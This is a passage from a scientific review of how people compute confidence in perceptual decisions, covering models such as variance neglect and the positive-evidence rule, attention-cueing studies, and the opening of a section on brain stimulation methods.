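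Besides asking people which patch was brighter, Mazor and colleagues gave them a detection task, which asked whether either patch was brighter than the background. At most one of them was. The total brightness matters here, because a rational observer who doesn't know which patch might be brighter should treat extra brightness in either as a reason to answer "yes". But when one patch really was brighter, random brightening of the other made people less likely to answer "yes", and less confident when they did. Mazor and colleagues call this a negative evidence bias, and they found it in all four experiments, with dots and colours as well as brightness.

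Deliberately brightening both patches still had the expected effect. People answered "yes" nine percentage points more often and with slightly more confidence, and they answered "no" with slightly less. The two results are compatible because the brighter patch had more influence than the other, so the combined effect of the patches still favoured "yes". An earlier version of the work, Mazor, Charles and colleagues' *Evidence weightings in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, described the detection results as a positive evidence bias. It measured bias relative to equal and opposite weights for the two patches, whereas the 2023 article measured it relative to what a rational observer would do.

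Several researchers have proposed that confidence in a choice between two stimuli uses the mechanisms of detection. If so, people who rely heavily on total evidence in one task should also do so in the other. Mazor and colleagues found no such correlation, but they had too few people in the laboratory and too few trials per person online to rule one out.

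## Finding out which computation produced the confidence difference

Several different computations predict the overall-strength effect, so the effect alone can't show how people compute confidence. To tell these computations apart, researchers need cases where their predictions differ. As before, C is the evidence for the chosen answer and U is the evidence for the unchosen one.

### The positive-evidence and balance-of-evidence rules

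Confidence is C under the positive-evidence rule and C − U under the balance-of-evidence rule. The positive-evidence rule makes an odd prediction when only the weaker option gains evidence. Rahnev simulates a person deciding which of two circles contains more dots. One circle always has 100 dots, and the other has either 80 or 99. The internal evidence for each circle varies around its true number of dots with a standard deviation of 15, and the simulated person picks the circle with the higher value. Confidence is high when C exceeds 110 under the positive-evidence rule, or when C − U exceeds 15 under the balance-of-evidence rule.

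| | 100 against 80 dots | 100 against 99 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 52% |
| High confidence, positive-evidence rule | 27% | 43% |
| High confidence, balance-of-evidence rule | 64% | 48% |

The positive-evidence rule gives higher confidence on the harder pair, where accuracy is close to chance. With 99 dots, the second circle also often produces a value above 110, so the larger of the two values is higher on average. Other standard deviations and cut-offs give the same reversal. People are less accurate and less confident on the harder pair, as the balance-of-evidence rule predicts.

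This rules out complete neglect of U, at least for dots, but not the milder underweighting that Mazor and colleagues found. Suppose confidence is wC − (1 − w)U, where w = 0.5 corresponds to the balance-of-evidence rule and w = 1 to the positive-evidence rule. In Rahnev's simulation, C averages 102 for the easy pair and 108 for the hard one, and U averages 78 and 91. Average confidence is higher for the easy pair when w is below about 0.68. An observer could therefore give the chosen evidence twice the weight of the unchosen evidence and still be less confident about the harder pair. Both complete neglect and underweighting of U would support claim 2, because the choice itself weighs both sides equally.

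With more than two possible answers, neither rule is enough. Rahnev describes a task in which people picked the most common of several dot colours. They were more accurate but less confident with 98, 72 and 72 dots than with 98, 84 and 48. The lead over the runner-up is 26 dots in the first display and 14 in the second, so a rule based on that lead predicts the wrong order of confidence. With the settings above, the positive-evidence rule narrowly gets the order right, giving high confidence on 22% of trials for the first display and 24% for the second. A rule based on the lead over the average of the other colours also gets it right, since that lead is 26 dots in the first display and 32 in the second. But this rule predicts the wrong order for another pair of displays, because people were more confident with 100, 80 and 60 dots, where the lead is 30, than with 100, 80, 30, 30 and 30, where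 it is 57.5.

### Fits to ordinary data

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, fitted 14 models of confidence to three large data sets. In one, people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. In the others, they judged the tilt of a grating or the direction of moving dots. The table ranks three of the models by the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Plain signal detection theory is the table's version of the balance-of-evidence rule.

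| Data set | Positive-evidence rule | Partial version | Balance-of-evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: 59 people, one difficulty | 11th of 12 | 5th | 9th |
| Gratings: 20 people, three contrasts | 12th of 14 | 7th | 9th |
| Moving dots: 45 people, eight coherences | 1st of 14 | 4th | 8th |

Rahnev's later review reports similar ranks for the positive-evidence rule, which came 12th, 11th and 2nd of 13. The fairest comparison is with the balance-of-evidence rule, because it has the same number of free parameters. The positive-evidence rule did worse than that rule on two data sets and much better on the third.

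The likely reason is how confident people were when they made errors. With gratings, higher contrast made people more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. With moving dots, higher coherence made them more confident in both cases. The positive-evidence rule always predicts the second pattern, because an error on a strong stimulus requires even stronger evidence for the wrong answer.

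The rule also predicts a metacognitive efficiency of about 0.5 for everyone, probably because it discards half the evidence, but people's efficiency varies widely. This counts only against the rule in its simplest form, since versions with extra noise and late evidence can produce a range of values.

In the first two data sets the best model was signal detection theory with random jitter in the confidence criteria, where the jitter grows with a criterion's distance from the choice criterion. For the moving dots, Shekhar and Rahnev then tried a new model that combined this jitter with a visibility signal. Without the noise, the visibility part is

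confidence signal = (1 − w) × internal evidence + w × (stimulus strength − average strength)

with the visibility term counted in favour of whichever answer the person chose. Here too, stronger stimuli can raise confidence on errors. By the Akaike criterion, this model beat the positive-evidence rule by 215 points. When the researchers allowed different people to follow different models, the positive-evidence rule stayed marginally ahead, with an estimated 41% of people against 38%.

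The visibility signal is a part of confidence that depends on the strength of the stimulus, not on the noisy evidence of the particular trial. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (2022) treats such stimulus cues as a separate family of explanations, alongside computed probabilities and the strength of the decision evidence. A confidence difference produced by a visible cue such as contrast would not support claim 1.

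The result for moving dots also depends on the fits' assumption that noise stays constant while the signal grows with coherence. If noise grows as well, the balance-of-evidence rule can also predict rising confidence on errors. Suppose the average evidence moves from ±0.5 to ±2 while its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. An observer who reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 from zero will do so on 7% of errors with the weak stimulus and 25% with the strong one.

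None of the three data sets included a manipulation of overall strength. Shekhar and Rahnev chose simple tasks to avoid having to guess how a manipulation changes internal noise. The rankings are therefore evidence against the positive-evidence rule as a general theory of confidence, but only indirect evidence about why strong displays raise confidence at matched accuracy.

### Variance neglect

Variance neglect explains the effect with a single rule for choice and confidence. Take two conditions on the single line of signal detection theory. In the quiet condition, left- and right-tilted gratings give average evidence of −0.5 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. In the noisy condition, the averages are −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 2. In both, d' is 1 and an unbiased observer is right 69% of the time. Suppose she reports high confidence whenever x is more than 1.5 from zero.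 For a right-tilted grating, the chances that x lies above +1.5 or below −1.5 are

quiet condition: 16% + 2% = 18%

noisy condition: 40% + 11% = 51%

A left-tilted grating gives the same totals. She reports high confidence almost three times as often in the noisy condition, with no gain in accuracy. Her mistake is to treat the same x as equally good evidence in both conditions. If the average evidence is ±μ and the standard deviation is σ, the bell curves give

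log odds that "right" is correct = 2μx / σ²

At x = 1.5, "right" has an 82% chance of being correct in the quiet condition and a 68% chance in the noisy one. To require the same 82% in both, she would have to double her threshold to 3 in the noisy condition, which would bring high confidence back down to 18% of trials.

A difference can appear even if she partly adjusts for the noise. If she moves the threshold halfway, to 2.25, she still reports high confidence on 32% of noisy trials. This matters because later experiments showed that people take some account of their own uncertainty, although early proposals had assumed identical thresholds in both conditions. In a 2021 experiment, Rahnev mixed trials with low and high external noise. People adjusted for the large difference in noise, but not enough, as if the threshold for each condition had shifted toward the other. Accuracy and response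 times were equal, but confidence differed considerably.

If the attraction comes from mixing the conditions, running them in separate blocks should shrink the confidence difference, whereas the positive-evidence rule predicts the same difference either way. An unchanged difference would be weaker evidence for the positive-evidence rule than a smaller one would be against it, since people may carry their thresholds from one block to the next.

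Variance neglect can also reproduce the crossover that looked like good evidence for claim 2, in which meta-d' rose for one answer and fell for the other. Suppose a stronger right-hand grating moves the average evidence from +0.5 to +2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, while left-hand gratings stay at −0.5 and 1. When the observer wrongly answers "left", the evidence is then on average 1.05 from the criterion instead of 0.64, while for correct "left" answers it stays at 1.01. Confidence in "left" no longer separates correct from wrong answers, even though the observer uses the same x for choice and confidence. Confidence in "right" becomes more informative, because the average distance rises from 1.01 to 2.58 for correct answers and stays at 0.64 for wrong ones.

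Choices and ratings alone can't confirm variance neglect, because they don't reveal the scale of x. Halving every number in the noisy condition, including the threshold, gives the quiet condition with a threshold of 0.75 and leaves the choices and ratings unchanged. An observer whose noise doubled and one who only lowered the threshold for high ratings would therefore give the same data. Distinguishing them requires measuring the internal variance. In the recordings from monkeys watching volatile motion, which measured it, the variance rose when the motion was weak. Rahnev considers variance neglect the most promising explanation for most known dissociations, partly because it is also supported by simulations with artificial networks, where researchers can read the internal evidence directly.

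Variance neglect supports only claim 1. It works like turning up the amplifier in the box with two light sensors. It even counts somewhat against claim 3, since a process that accurately estimated the reliability of the evidence would correct for the extra noise. Partial adjustment is weak evidence for claim 3, because when the experimenter adds noise to the display, people can see the noise and lower their confidence for that reason. It would be better evidence if people adjusted their confidence to changes in internal noise that they couldn't infer from the display.

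An observer's belief about reliability can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the display. Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, make this belief an explicit part of their model. Leaving out the effect of decision time, their formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αE + β)))

where E is the net evidence for the chosen answer, α is how reliable the observer takes the evidence to be, and β raises or lowers confidence regardless of the evidence. In the worked example, the correct α is 1 in the quiet condition and 0.5 in the noisy one, and variance neglect means using the same α for both.

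They fitted the model to data from an experiment in which people received made-up scores during training that rated them better than, equal to or worse than others. In the later test phase, better scores made people more confident without changing their accuracy or response times. In the fits, α was lower after negative feedback and β was higher after positive feedback. Claim 3 requires an estimate of reliability. These people seem to have had one, but the made-up scores had shifted it, so the change in confidence did not come from monitoring their own evidence.

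### Accounts in which the bias is rational

If more total evidence usually does mean that an answer is more likely to be correct, it makes sense to become more confident. Miyoshi and Lau (2020), in *A decision-congruent heuristic gives superior metacognitive sensitivity under realistic variance assumptions*, argue that this holds when evidence for the stimulus that is present varies more than evidence for the one that is absent. Suppose the evidence for the true answer has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and the evidence for the other answer has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With R and L as the evidence for "right" and "left", the bell curves give

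log odds that "right" is correct = (R − L)(R + L + 2) / 4

The total, R + L, now multiplies the difference. With R = 1.5 and L = 0.5, "right" has a 73% chance of being correct. With R = 3.5 and L = 2.5, the difference is the same, but the chance is 88%. When the variances were equal, the chance was 73% in both cases.

An observer who has learned this relationship from ordinary experience will misjudge her chance of being correct in an overall-strength experiment, because the experimenter raises the total without making the answer any more likely to be correct. She still uses one set of probabilities both to choose the more probable answer and to report its probability, so this account supports only claim 1. Researchers could test the account by recording internal evidence while repeating the same stimuli. If it is right, among trials with equal R − L, those with a larger R + L should more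 often be correct.

*Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* objects that this account leaves the unequal variance itself unexplained. Its authors, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, keep the variances equal and change the number of hypotheses instead. The experimenter offers two answers, but the observer may be considering k possible stimuli. She has evidence x₁ to xₖ, one number for each hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 1. The average is μ for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others. The likelihood of the whole set of numbers if hypothesis i is true is proportional to

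exp(−½[(xᵢ − μ)² + the sum of the other x²]) = exp(μxᵢ) × exp(−½[μ² + the sum of all x²])

The last factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in Bayes' rule if all hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. The probability of the chosen answer, a, is then

Pₐ = exp(μxₐ) / [exp(μx₁) + … + exp(μxₖ)]

This formula is known as the softmax. To see how strongly each piece of evidence moves confidence, take the slope of Pₐ:

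slope for the chosen evidence = μPₐ(1 − Pₐ)

slope for the evidence for a rival i = −μPₐPᵢ

The ratio of their sizes is (1 − Pₐ) / Pᵢ, the probability of all rivals together divided by the probability of one. With two hypotheses there is only one rival, so the ratio is 1 and confidence is equally sensitive to both sides. With ten hypotheses and equal evidence for the nine rivals, the rivals are equally probable and the ratio is 9. This is because evidence for the chosen answer makes all nine rivals less probable, while evidence for one rival makes only that rival more probable.

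When the evidence rises from 1.5 against 0.5 to 3.5 against 2.5, as before, with the eight other hypotheses at 0 and μ = 1, confidence rises from 32% to 62%. The ratio of sensitivities falls from 5.9 to 1.7, because the evidence for the rejected answer has grown while the evidence for the other eight has stayed at 0. This account therefore predicts that the bias fades when the evidence for both answers is very strong, with confidence levelling off at 73% in this example. The positive-evidence rule predicts that confidence keeps rising unless people reach the top of the rating scale.

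The extra hypotheses don't affect accuracy, because they cancel when the observer compares the two permitted answers, but they make her confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They can also push her confidence below 50% even when she has not detected an error. When her confidence is 32%, the chosen answer is still the most probable of the ten, and the rejected one has a probability of only 12%.

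This observer may not be rational, because someone who knows that the grating can only tilt left or right should give the other eight hypotheses no weight. Her confidence would then be 73% both times. Kozyra and colleagues reply that people may still be sensitive to a grating's size, contrast and spacing even when only its tilt matters. To test their account, they propose showing people the same stimuli but leading them to expect a wider range. This should strengthen the bias if the account is right.

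Under this account, a single set of probabilities yields both the choice and the confidence, so claim 1 is enough, as it is with unequal variance. Evidence for the extra hypotheses changes confidence without changing the choice, which resembles claim 2, but this happens because the experimenter allows only two answers.

### Weakly inhibited neurons

The researchers behind *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, who reported the crossover experiment, propose a neural mechanism. Neurons that favour one answer inhibit neurons that favour the other, some more strongly than others. In a simplified version, a neuron signals

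evidence for its own answer − v × evidence for the other answer

where v is the strength of the inhibition. A neuron with v near 1 signals the difference between the two sides, and one with v near 0 signals little more than the evidence for its own answer. If confidence depends mainly on weakly inhibited neurons, it will rise with total evidence.

This would support claim 2, because confidence would draw on a different mix of neurons from the choice. It also gives the partial positive-evidence rule a physical basis. Researchers could test it by measuring how strongly each neuron is inhibited and checking whether the weakly inhibited ones predict confidence better than they predict the choice. The recordings from epilepsy patients fit this idea, since signals against the choice helped predict the choice but not confidence. But those recordings came from electrodes on the surface of the brain,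 which pool the activity of many neurons and can't measure how strongly each is inhibited.

The mechanism seems to conflict with the many-hypotheses account, which attributes the bias to more competition between alternatives, not less. Kozyra and colleagues suggest the two may be compatible. When many hypotheses compete, evidence for any single rival has little effect on confidence, and a weakly inhibited neuron might let the brain approximate this with few resources.

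### Asking for the weaker option

The experiment with two clouds of dots is a useful test of all these accounts. Increasing the total number of dots raised confidence when people looked for the cloud with more dots and lowered it when they looked for the one with fewer. According to Rahnev, another team later found something similar. The table shows how confidence changes when the evidence for the two options rises from 1.5 and 0.5 to 3.5 and 2.5. For the positive-evidence rule, the evidence that an option is the weaker one is the option's value with the sign reversed.

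| Account | Asked for the stronger option | Asked for the weaker option |
|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses, equal variance | 73% → 73% | 73% → 73% |
| Two hypotheses, unequal variance | 73% → 88% | 73% → 88% |
| Ten hypotheses | 32% → 62% | 88% → 77% |
| Positive-evidence rule | 1.5 → 3.5 | −0.5 → −2.5 |

With only two hypotheses, "this one is weaker" means the same as "the other one is stronger", so confidence cannot depend on which question is asked. With ten hypotheses, confidence that an option is the weaker one becomes 1 minus the probability assigned to it. Both slopes keep their size but change sign. Evidence for the option the observer picks still has a larger effect than evidence for the other option, but now lowers her confidence, so her confidence falls when both rise together. Kozyra and colleagues argue that accounts based on how the brain represents the stimulus cannot easily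 explain such a quick reversal, because that representation should not change with the instructions.

Variance neglect has the same problem. If more dots mean more noise, more dots will raise confidence under a fixed threshold, whichever cloud people look for. Variance neglect may still contribute to the effect, but it can't fully explain the results for these dots. The positive-evidence rule can explain them only if the brain recodes the evidence to suit the question, and tuned inhibition needs a similar change in how the brain computes confidence from the neurons' signals.

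The many-hypotheses account correctly predicts the directions of both changes in confidence, but not their relative sizes. In the table, confidence rises more than it falls, but in people it fell more than it rose. This may be because accuracy was not matched in the experiment on people. Repeating that experiment with matched accuracy would show whether the reversal still occurs and, if so, whether the rise and fall have the predicted sizes.

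### Where this leaves claim 3

An observer can show the overall-strength effect under any of these accounts without a separate process that represents her decision and estimates its reliability, so the effect can't establish claim 3. Fleming and Daw's second-order model contains such a process. Shekhar and Rahnev included it in their comparison and, as far as they knew, were the first to fit it to real data. The model ranked 3rd of 12 on the letters, 13th of 14 on the gratings and 12th of 14 on the moving dots.

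Those low ranks are not strong evidence against a separate process. The model also matched people's accuracy poorly on the gratings and moving dots, so its account of confidence was not the only reason it fit poorly. When Shekhar and Rahnev fitted the model to data simulated from it, they could not reliably recover ρ, the correlation between the evidence for the choice and the evidence for confidence, in any of the three designs. Since ρ determines how separate the two signals are, even a good fit to ordinary choices and ratings would have provided little evidence about claim 3.

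## Changing attention or the position of the stimulus

Unlike a stronger display, attention can change the internal evidence without changing the stimulus, because the same grating produces a better signal when the observer attends to it. Researchers have used this to test whether confidence follows the observer's internal state, and some have also argued for a separate confidence process, as in claim 3. But their experiments have given conflicting results on whether attention raises confidence more or less than accuracy.

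### The cueing procedure

In a typical experiment, the observer keeps her eyes on the centre of the screen. An arrow points to where she will probably have to judge a stimulus, and she shifts her attention there without moving her eyes. Stimuli then appear in several places at once. After they disappear, a second arrow shows which one to judge. The two arrows agree on perhaps 70 or 80% of trials, so following the first usually helps. On the remaining trials, she has to judge a stimulus she was not attending to.

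Attention usually makes people more accurate, so researchers lower the contrast of attended stimuli until d' is the same with and without attention. The unattended stimuli then have higher contrast, which might itself raise confidence. Researchers can also keep the contrast equal and let d' differ. If people are then more confident about the unattended stimuli even though they judge them less accurately, higher contrast can't be the reason.

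### Higher visibility without attention

Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011) used both versions. Four patches of visual noise appeared around the centre of the screen for about a third of a second. Each arrow pointed along one of the two diagonals, and both arrows marked the same diagonal on 70% of trials. Each diagonal had a 50% chance of containing gratings. In the detection task, people reported whether the diagonal marked by the second arrow contained any. Each person completed 960 trials.

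With d' matched, nine people answered "yes" more readily for the unattended diagonal (p = 0.028), with more hits and more false alarms there. The effect also appeared in four control experiments with five to ten people each, in which the researchers rewarded unbiased answers with money, added feedback after every trial, shortened the display to 50 milliseconds, or tracked eye movements. When contrast was equal, people still said "yes" more readily without attention at the two lowest contrasts, but not at the two highest.

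In the discrimination task, people reported whether the gratings tilted left or right and rated how visible the tilt was. When d' was matched between attended and unattended gratings, nine people gave higher visibility ratings to the unattended ones (p = 0.017). When contrast was equal instead, six people rated unattended gratings as more visible at the two lowest contrasts (p = 0.06 and 0.04) and less visible at the highest (p = 0.04).

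These groups are small, and a non-significant difference in d' among nine people is weak evidence that d' was matched. The results at equal contrast are more persuasive, because attention raised d' but lowered visibility ratings for faint gratings.

The researchers explain their findings by proposing that attention makes internal evidence less variable, but people use the same criterion with and without attention. This extends variance neglect to detection. For example, the evidence might have a standard deviation of 1 with attention and 2 without, while the observer answers "yes" whenever it exceeds 1 in both cases.

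| Average evidence | "Yes" with attention | "Yes" without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no grating) | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |

A grating that produces average evidence of 1 with attention has the same d' as one that produces 2 without it. For these two gratings, the observer has 50% hits and 16% false alarms with attention, and 69% hits and 31% false alarms without it. The signal detection criterion c calculated from these rates is 0.5 with attention and 0 without, although her threshold never moved. For gratings of equal strength, the difference in c is 0.38 when the average evidence is 0.5 and disappears when it is 2. This matches the pattern in the detection task at equal contrast.

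In the researchers' fits, attention roughly halved the standard deviation of the evidence. The researchers estimated this model's probability at between 0.56 and 0.93 in the four experiments, and at no more than 0.24 for either of two simpler models in which attention left the variability unchanged. They also considered whether attention might instead lower the average evidence. To explain the matched detection results, attention would have to lower the average for empty patches by 0.7 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with recordings showing that attention boosts neural responses. In the discrimination task, shifting the evidence would favour one tilt over the other, but the researchers found no such bias.

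Rahnev, Bahdo and colleagues (2012) looked for the variability in brain activity, rather than inferring it from behaviour by fitting a standard deviation. They measured how attentive people were just before a stimulus using activity in the dorsal attention network, a set of brain areas involved in directing attention. When this activity was low, people were more confident, and the response of a motion-sensitive area varied more from trial to trial. Brain imaging pools the activity of many neurons, so it does not directly measure the evidence behind a choice. But testing variance neglect requires this kind of measurement, and the result agrees with the model.

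### Experiments that disagree about confidence

Some experiments with confidence ratings had similar results. Rahnev reports that Wilimzig and colleagues (2008) found that a cue made people more accurate at judging the tilt of brief gratings but did not affect their confidence. Recht and colleagues (2019) manipulated attention in time using the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second one that soon follows. People were much more accurate when the second target came immediately after the first than when it came two or three images later, but they were equally confident.

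Other experiments found a larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. *Selective Attention Increases Choice Certainty in Human Decision Making* (Zizlsperger, Sauvigny and Haarmeier, 2012) tested 41 people with moving dots. In two experiments, an arrow directed attention to the left or right of the screen. In two others, red and green dots shared an area, and the colour of the central point showed which dots to attend to. The cue was right on 80% of trials. People chose between four directions of motion, then either rated their confidence from 0 to 3 or bet 1 or 10 points on their answer.

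Attention raised both accuracy and confidence. To compare the two effects, Zizlsperger and colleagues converted each measure into units of its own standard deviation. Confidence rose more than accuracy in three of the four experiments, with a trend in that direction in the fourth. This comparison is less reliable than comparing confidence at matched d', because dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes a change look larger, and average ratings can vary less than percentages of correct answers, which fluctuate by chance.

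Their finding that attention also raised confidence on errors is harder to dismiss. In the simple bell-curve model with two answers, a stronger signal lowers confidence on errors, so a boost to the signal alone would not explain the result. The positive-evidence rule could explain it, as could attention that amplifies both signal and noise. Confidence on errors would also rise if people trusted any answer more when the cue had directed them to the right dots.

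*The Influence of Endogenous and Exogenous Spatial Attention on Decision Confidence* (Kurtz, Shapcott and colleagues, 2017) compared voluntary attention with the reflexive kind that a sudden flash attracts. People saw a grating in one of eight places, then turned a second grating to match its tilt. To direct voluntary attention, a line at the centre pointed to the place for 300 to 500 milliseconds before the grating appeared. To attract reflexive attention, a dot flashed beside the place about 100 milliseconds before the grating. Both cues were always right, and a third condition had no cue. The table gives the averages for the 23 people in the analysis.

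| Condition | Error in reproduced tilt | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 27.5° | 0.65 |
| Reflexive attention | 25.1° | 0.66 |
| Voluntary attention | 23.6° | 0.72 |

Both cues reduced errors, but only the voluntary one raised confidence. Kurtz and colleagues also sorted each person's trials by the size of the error and found higher confidence with voluntary attention across the range of error sizes, which they call relative overconfidence. But trials with equal errors can differ in evidence, because a person with poor evidence sometimes gets the tilt right by luck. If voluntary attention improves the evidence, small errors are less often due to luck, and the higher confidence may be justified.

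The comparison between the two cues is better evidence. Errors did not differ reliably between them, but confidence was clearly higher with the voluntary cue (p = 0.002). However, *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention* describes experiments in which reflexive attention raised both confidence and performance. Those experiments compared cues in the right place with cues in the wrong place, whereas Kurtz and colleagues compared a correct cue with no cue, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

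Kurtz and colleagues suggest two reasons why Wilimzig's experiment found no effect on confidence. The instructions were to answer as fast and as accurately as possible, so participants may have rated their confidence before they had fully formed it. The task also had only two possible answers and may have been too easy when participants were paying attention. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks, which could have hidden a rise in confidence. Both reasons are plausible for this experiment, but they don't explain the higher visibility ratings at matched d' in the 2011 study.

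The results of Denison and colleagues (2018) fall in between. Rahnev reads them as suggesting that attention affects accuracy and confidence similarly. The largest recent project, by Tian and colleagues (2025), is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with competing views design and run experiments together. It found, in Rahnev's summary, that attention raises visibility more than accuracy. Maniscalco and Lau worked on both this project and the 2011 experiments, which suggested the opposite. The collaboration did not collect confidence ratings, so it can't settle the disagreement about confidence.

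| Experiment | Rating | Effect of attention on the rating, compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues | visibility | smaller, and reversed for faint gratings |
| Wilimzig and colleagues | confidence | smaller |
| Recht and colleagues | confidence | smaller |
| Denison and colleagues | confidence | similar |
| Zizlsperger and colleagues | confidence or bets | larger |
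| Kurtz and colleagues, voluntary attention | confidence | larger |
| Tian and colleagues | visibility | larger |

### Visibility and confidence

A visibility rating describes how clearly someone saw a stimulus, not how sure they are of their answer. Someone may see two lines clearly and have no idea which is longer, or be fairly sure of an answer with only a faint impression of the stimulus.

In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2016), 20 people were shown a small grating for a fifth of a second at one of six contrasts and reported whether it was horizontal or vertical. On every trial, they then used a joystick to rate how clearly they had seen the grating and how confident they were in their answer. Half the group rated visibility first, and the other half rated confidence first.

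Confidence ratings predicted whether an answer was correct better than visibility ratings did. When people judged the grating wrongly, higher contrast raised their visibility ratings but not their confidence. Confidence ratings were also higher than visibility ratings at every level of contrast, but this is less informative because the same point on the two scales may not mean the same thing.

The meaning of a visibility rating also depends on what people are asked to rate. In *Visibility Is Not Performance*, people rated the visibility of a whole display. Adding items made the task harder, but people reported similar clarity. With many items, they performed worst when the task depended on orientation, yet they rated those displays as more visible than the ones used for shape tasks. A person can see a crowded display clearly and still miss the one item she needs, so these ratings don't show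 that people overestimated their performance. The 2011 experiments avoided some of this ambiguity by telling people to rate the visibility of the tilt rather than the brightness of the stimulus.

There is also some evidence that attention is more closely tied to confidence than to visibility. Mazancieux describes an experiment in which people watched sequences of images containing faces while trying to spot colour changes in a cross on the images. They then rated how visible the faces were, judged their gender and rated their confidence in that judgement. Brain responses to the faces rose with both ratings. Brain responses linked to attention, and success at spotting the colour changes, rose with confidence but not with visibility. These correlations don't show that attention caused the confidence, but they are a good reason not to treat confidence and visibility ratings as interchangeable.

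Two ways of measuring visibility can give opposite results. Suppose a faint stimulus produces evidence with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1 when attended, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 when unattended. An observer who reports seeing the stimulus clearly whenever the evidence exceeds 2 will do so on 21% of attended trials and 31% of unattended ones, because the unattended evidence varies more. If she instead sees both stimuli at once and picks the one that looks stronger, she will pick the attended one 54% of the time, because this choice depends mostly on the means. Attention can therefore make stimuli look stronger in one task and less visible in another, even though it affects the evidence in the same way in both.

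### Stimuli away from the centre of gaze

Vision is less precise away from the centre of gaze, but people still have the impression of a detailed scene. Solovey and colleagues (2014) found that people are more willing to report a target in the periphery, as they also are when their attention is elsewhere. However, a liberal detection criterion like this doesn't show that they are overconfident, because someone can answer "yes" often and still know that many of those answers are unreliable.

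Odegaard, Chang and colleagues (2018) found overconfidence for crowded stimuli, whose neighbours make them hard to identify, compared with uncrowded ones. Both kinds were in the periphery, so the finding concerns clutter more directly than position. Pruitt and colleagues (2024) varied position itself, from 10 to 40 degrees from the centre of gaze, and found no dissociation between confidence and accuracy. Toscani and colleagues (2021) found underconfidence in the periphery in one experiment.

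Sharvashidze and colleagues (2025) then found overconfidence again when people categorised scenes, a task they chose because it resembles what peripheral vision evolved to do. Peripheral overconfidence may therefore depend on the task. Some researchers attribute it to a mistaken estimate of variability, much as they explain the effect of attention, but Rahnev considers it unresolved whether the two effects are linked.

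### What the observer learns from the cue

An attention cue changes the sensory signal and also gives the observer information she can use to decide how to respond. She knows which place is likely to matter, and by the time she answers, the second arrow has shown her whether she was attending to the right one. She may demand more evidence before answering "yes" about one place, or give lower confidence whenever the arrows disagree. Attention can also change how she uses prior information. Morales and colleagues (2015) found that people gave it less weight for attended than for unattended stimuli.

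This complicates even claim 1. If an observer lowers her rating by one point whenever the arrows disagree, attention will appear to affect her confidence, even though she is only responding to the arrows. *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention* addresses this by comparing trials within each cue condition. Errors were smaller on high-confidence trials even when the cue was equally helpful, so people were not basing their confidence on the cue alone. The brain-imaging experiment addresses the problem by tracking natural changes in attention before the stimulus.

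The difficulty for claim 2 is variance neglect. If attention makes the evidence less variable, as in the 2011 model, a single rule can produce different ratings at equal d'.

Kurtz and colleagues argue that only a separate process can explain why voluntary attention raised confidence more than performance. But their cue for voluntary attention was always correct and stayed on the screen for up to half a second, so participants had time to notice that they were well prepared. Participants could have added this knowledge to a single stream of evidence without estimating how reliable that evidence was. A cue that appears well after the stimulus would help test this, because it can give similar information without changing how people first see the stimulus.

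Missed targets seem to offer better evidence for claim 3. Kanai and colleagues found that when people missed a target because they were not attending, they were less confident that it was absent than when it really was absent. When they missed it because the image was faint or masked, their confidence did not differ from when the target was absent. These results might suggest that people know when their attention has lapsed and allow for it.

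In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020) asked 35 students to judge whether the second of two targets in a rapid stream of pictures contained an animal. The students missed some animals because of the attentional blink and others because the researchers had scrambled the picture. Accuracy was nearly the same in the two conditions, at 70.0% and 69.3%. When students answered "no animal", their confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the blink condition (p = 0.046). For "yes" answers, there was no reliable difference between the conditions.

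Kellij and colleagues showed with simulations that unequal variance can produce this pattern. If scrambled animals give more variable evidence, some fall far below the criterion, where the observer can't distinguish them from confident cases of "no animal". Misses from the attentional blink fall closer to the criterion and so come with less confidence. The observer can judge her confidence from one sample of evidence and its distance from the criterion, without knowing that her attention lapsed.

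## Stimulating the brain during a perceptual decision

An attention cue changes the internal evidence, but it also gives the observer information she can use in her rating. Brain stimulation largely avoids this problem because the experimenter shows the same grating with and without stimulation and changes only what happens in the brain. If confidence depended on the stimulus alone, stimulation could not affect it, so this design is the most direct test of claim 1.

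### Methods and controls

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher holds a coil against the head and sends a strong current through the coil for a fraction of a millisecond. The coil's magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain. The electric field alters the activity of neurons under the coil and in areas connected to them, as *Recognition and Processing of Visual Information after Neuronavigated Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Session* explains.

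To find the visual cortex, researchers move the coil over the back of the head until the person sees a phosphene, a flash not caused by light. To find the motor cortex, they look for a twitch in the hand. Stimulating most other regions produces no such effect, according to *Mapping the visual brain areas susceptible to phosphene induction through brain stimulation*, so researchers use a brain scan or measure a fixed distance from the spot that makes the hand twitch. The timing also depends on the region. Pulses to the visual cortex disturb vision most when delivered about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, while researchers usually stimulate the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, later.

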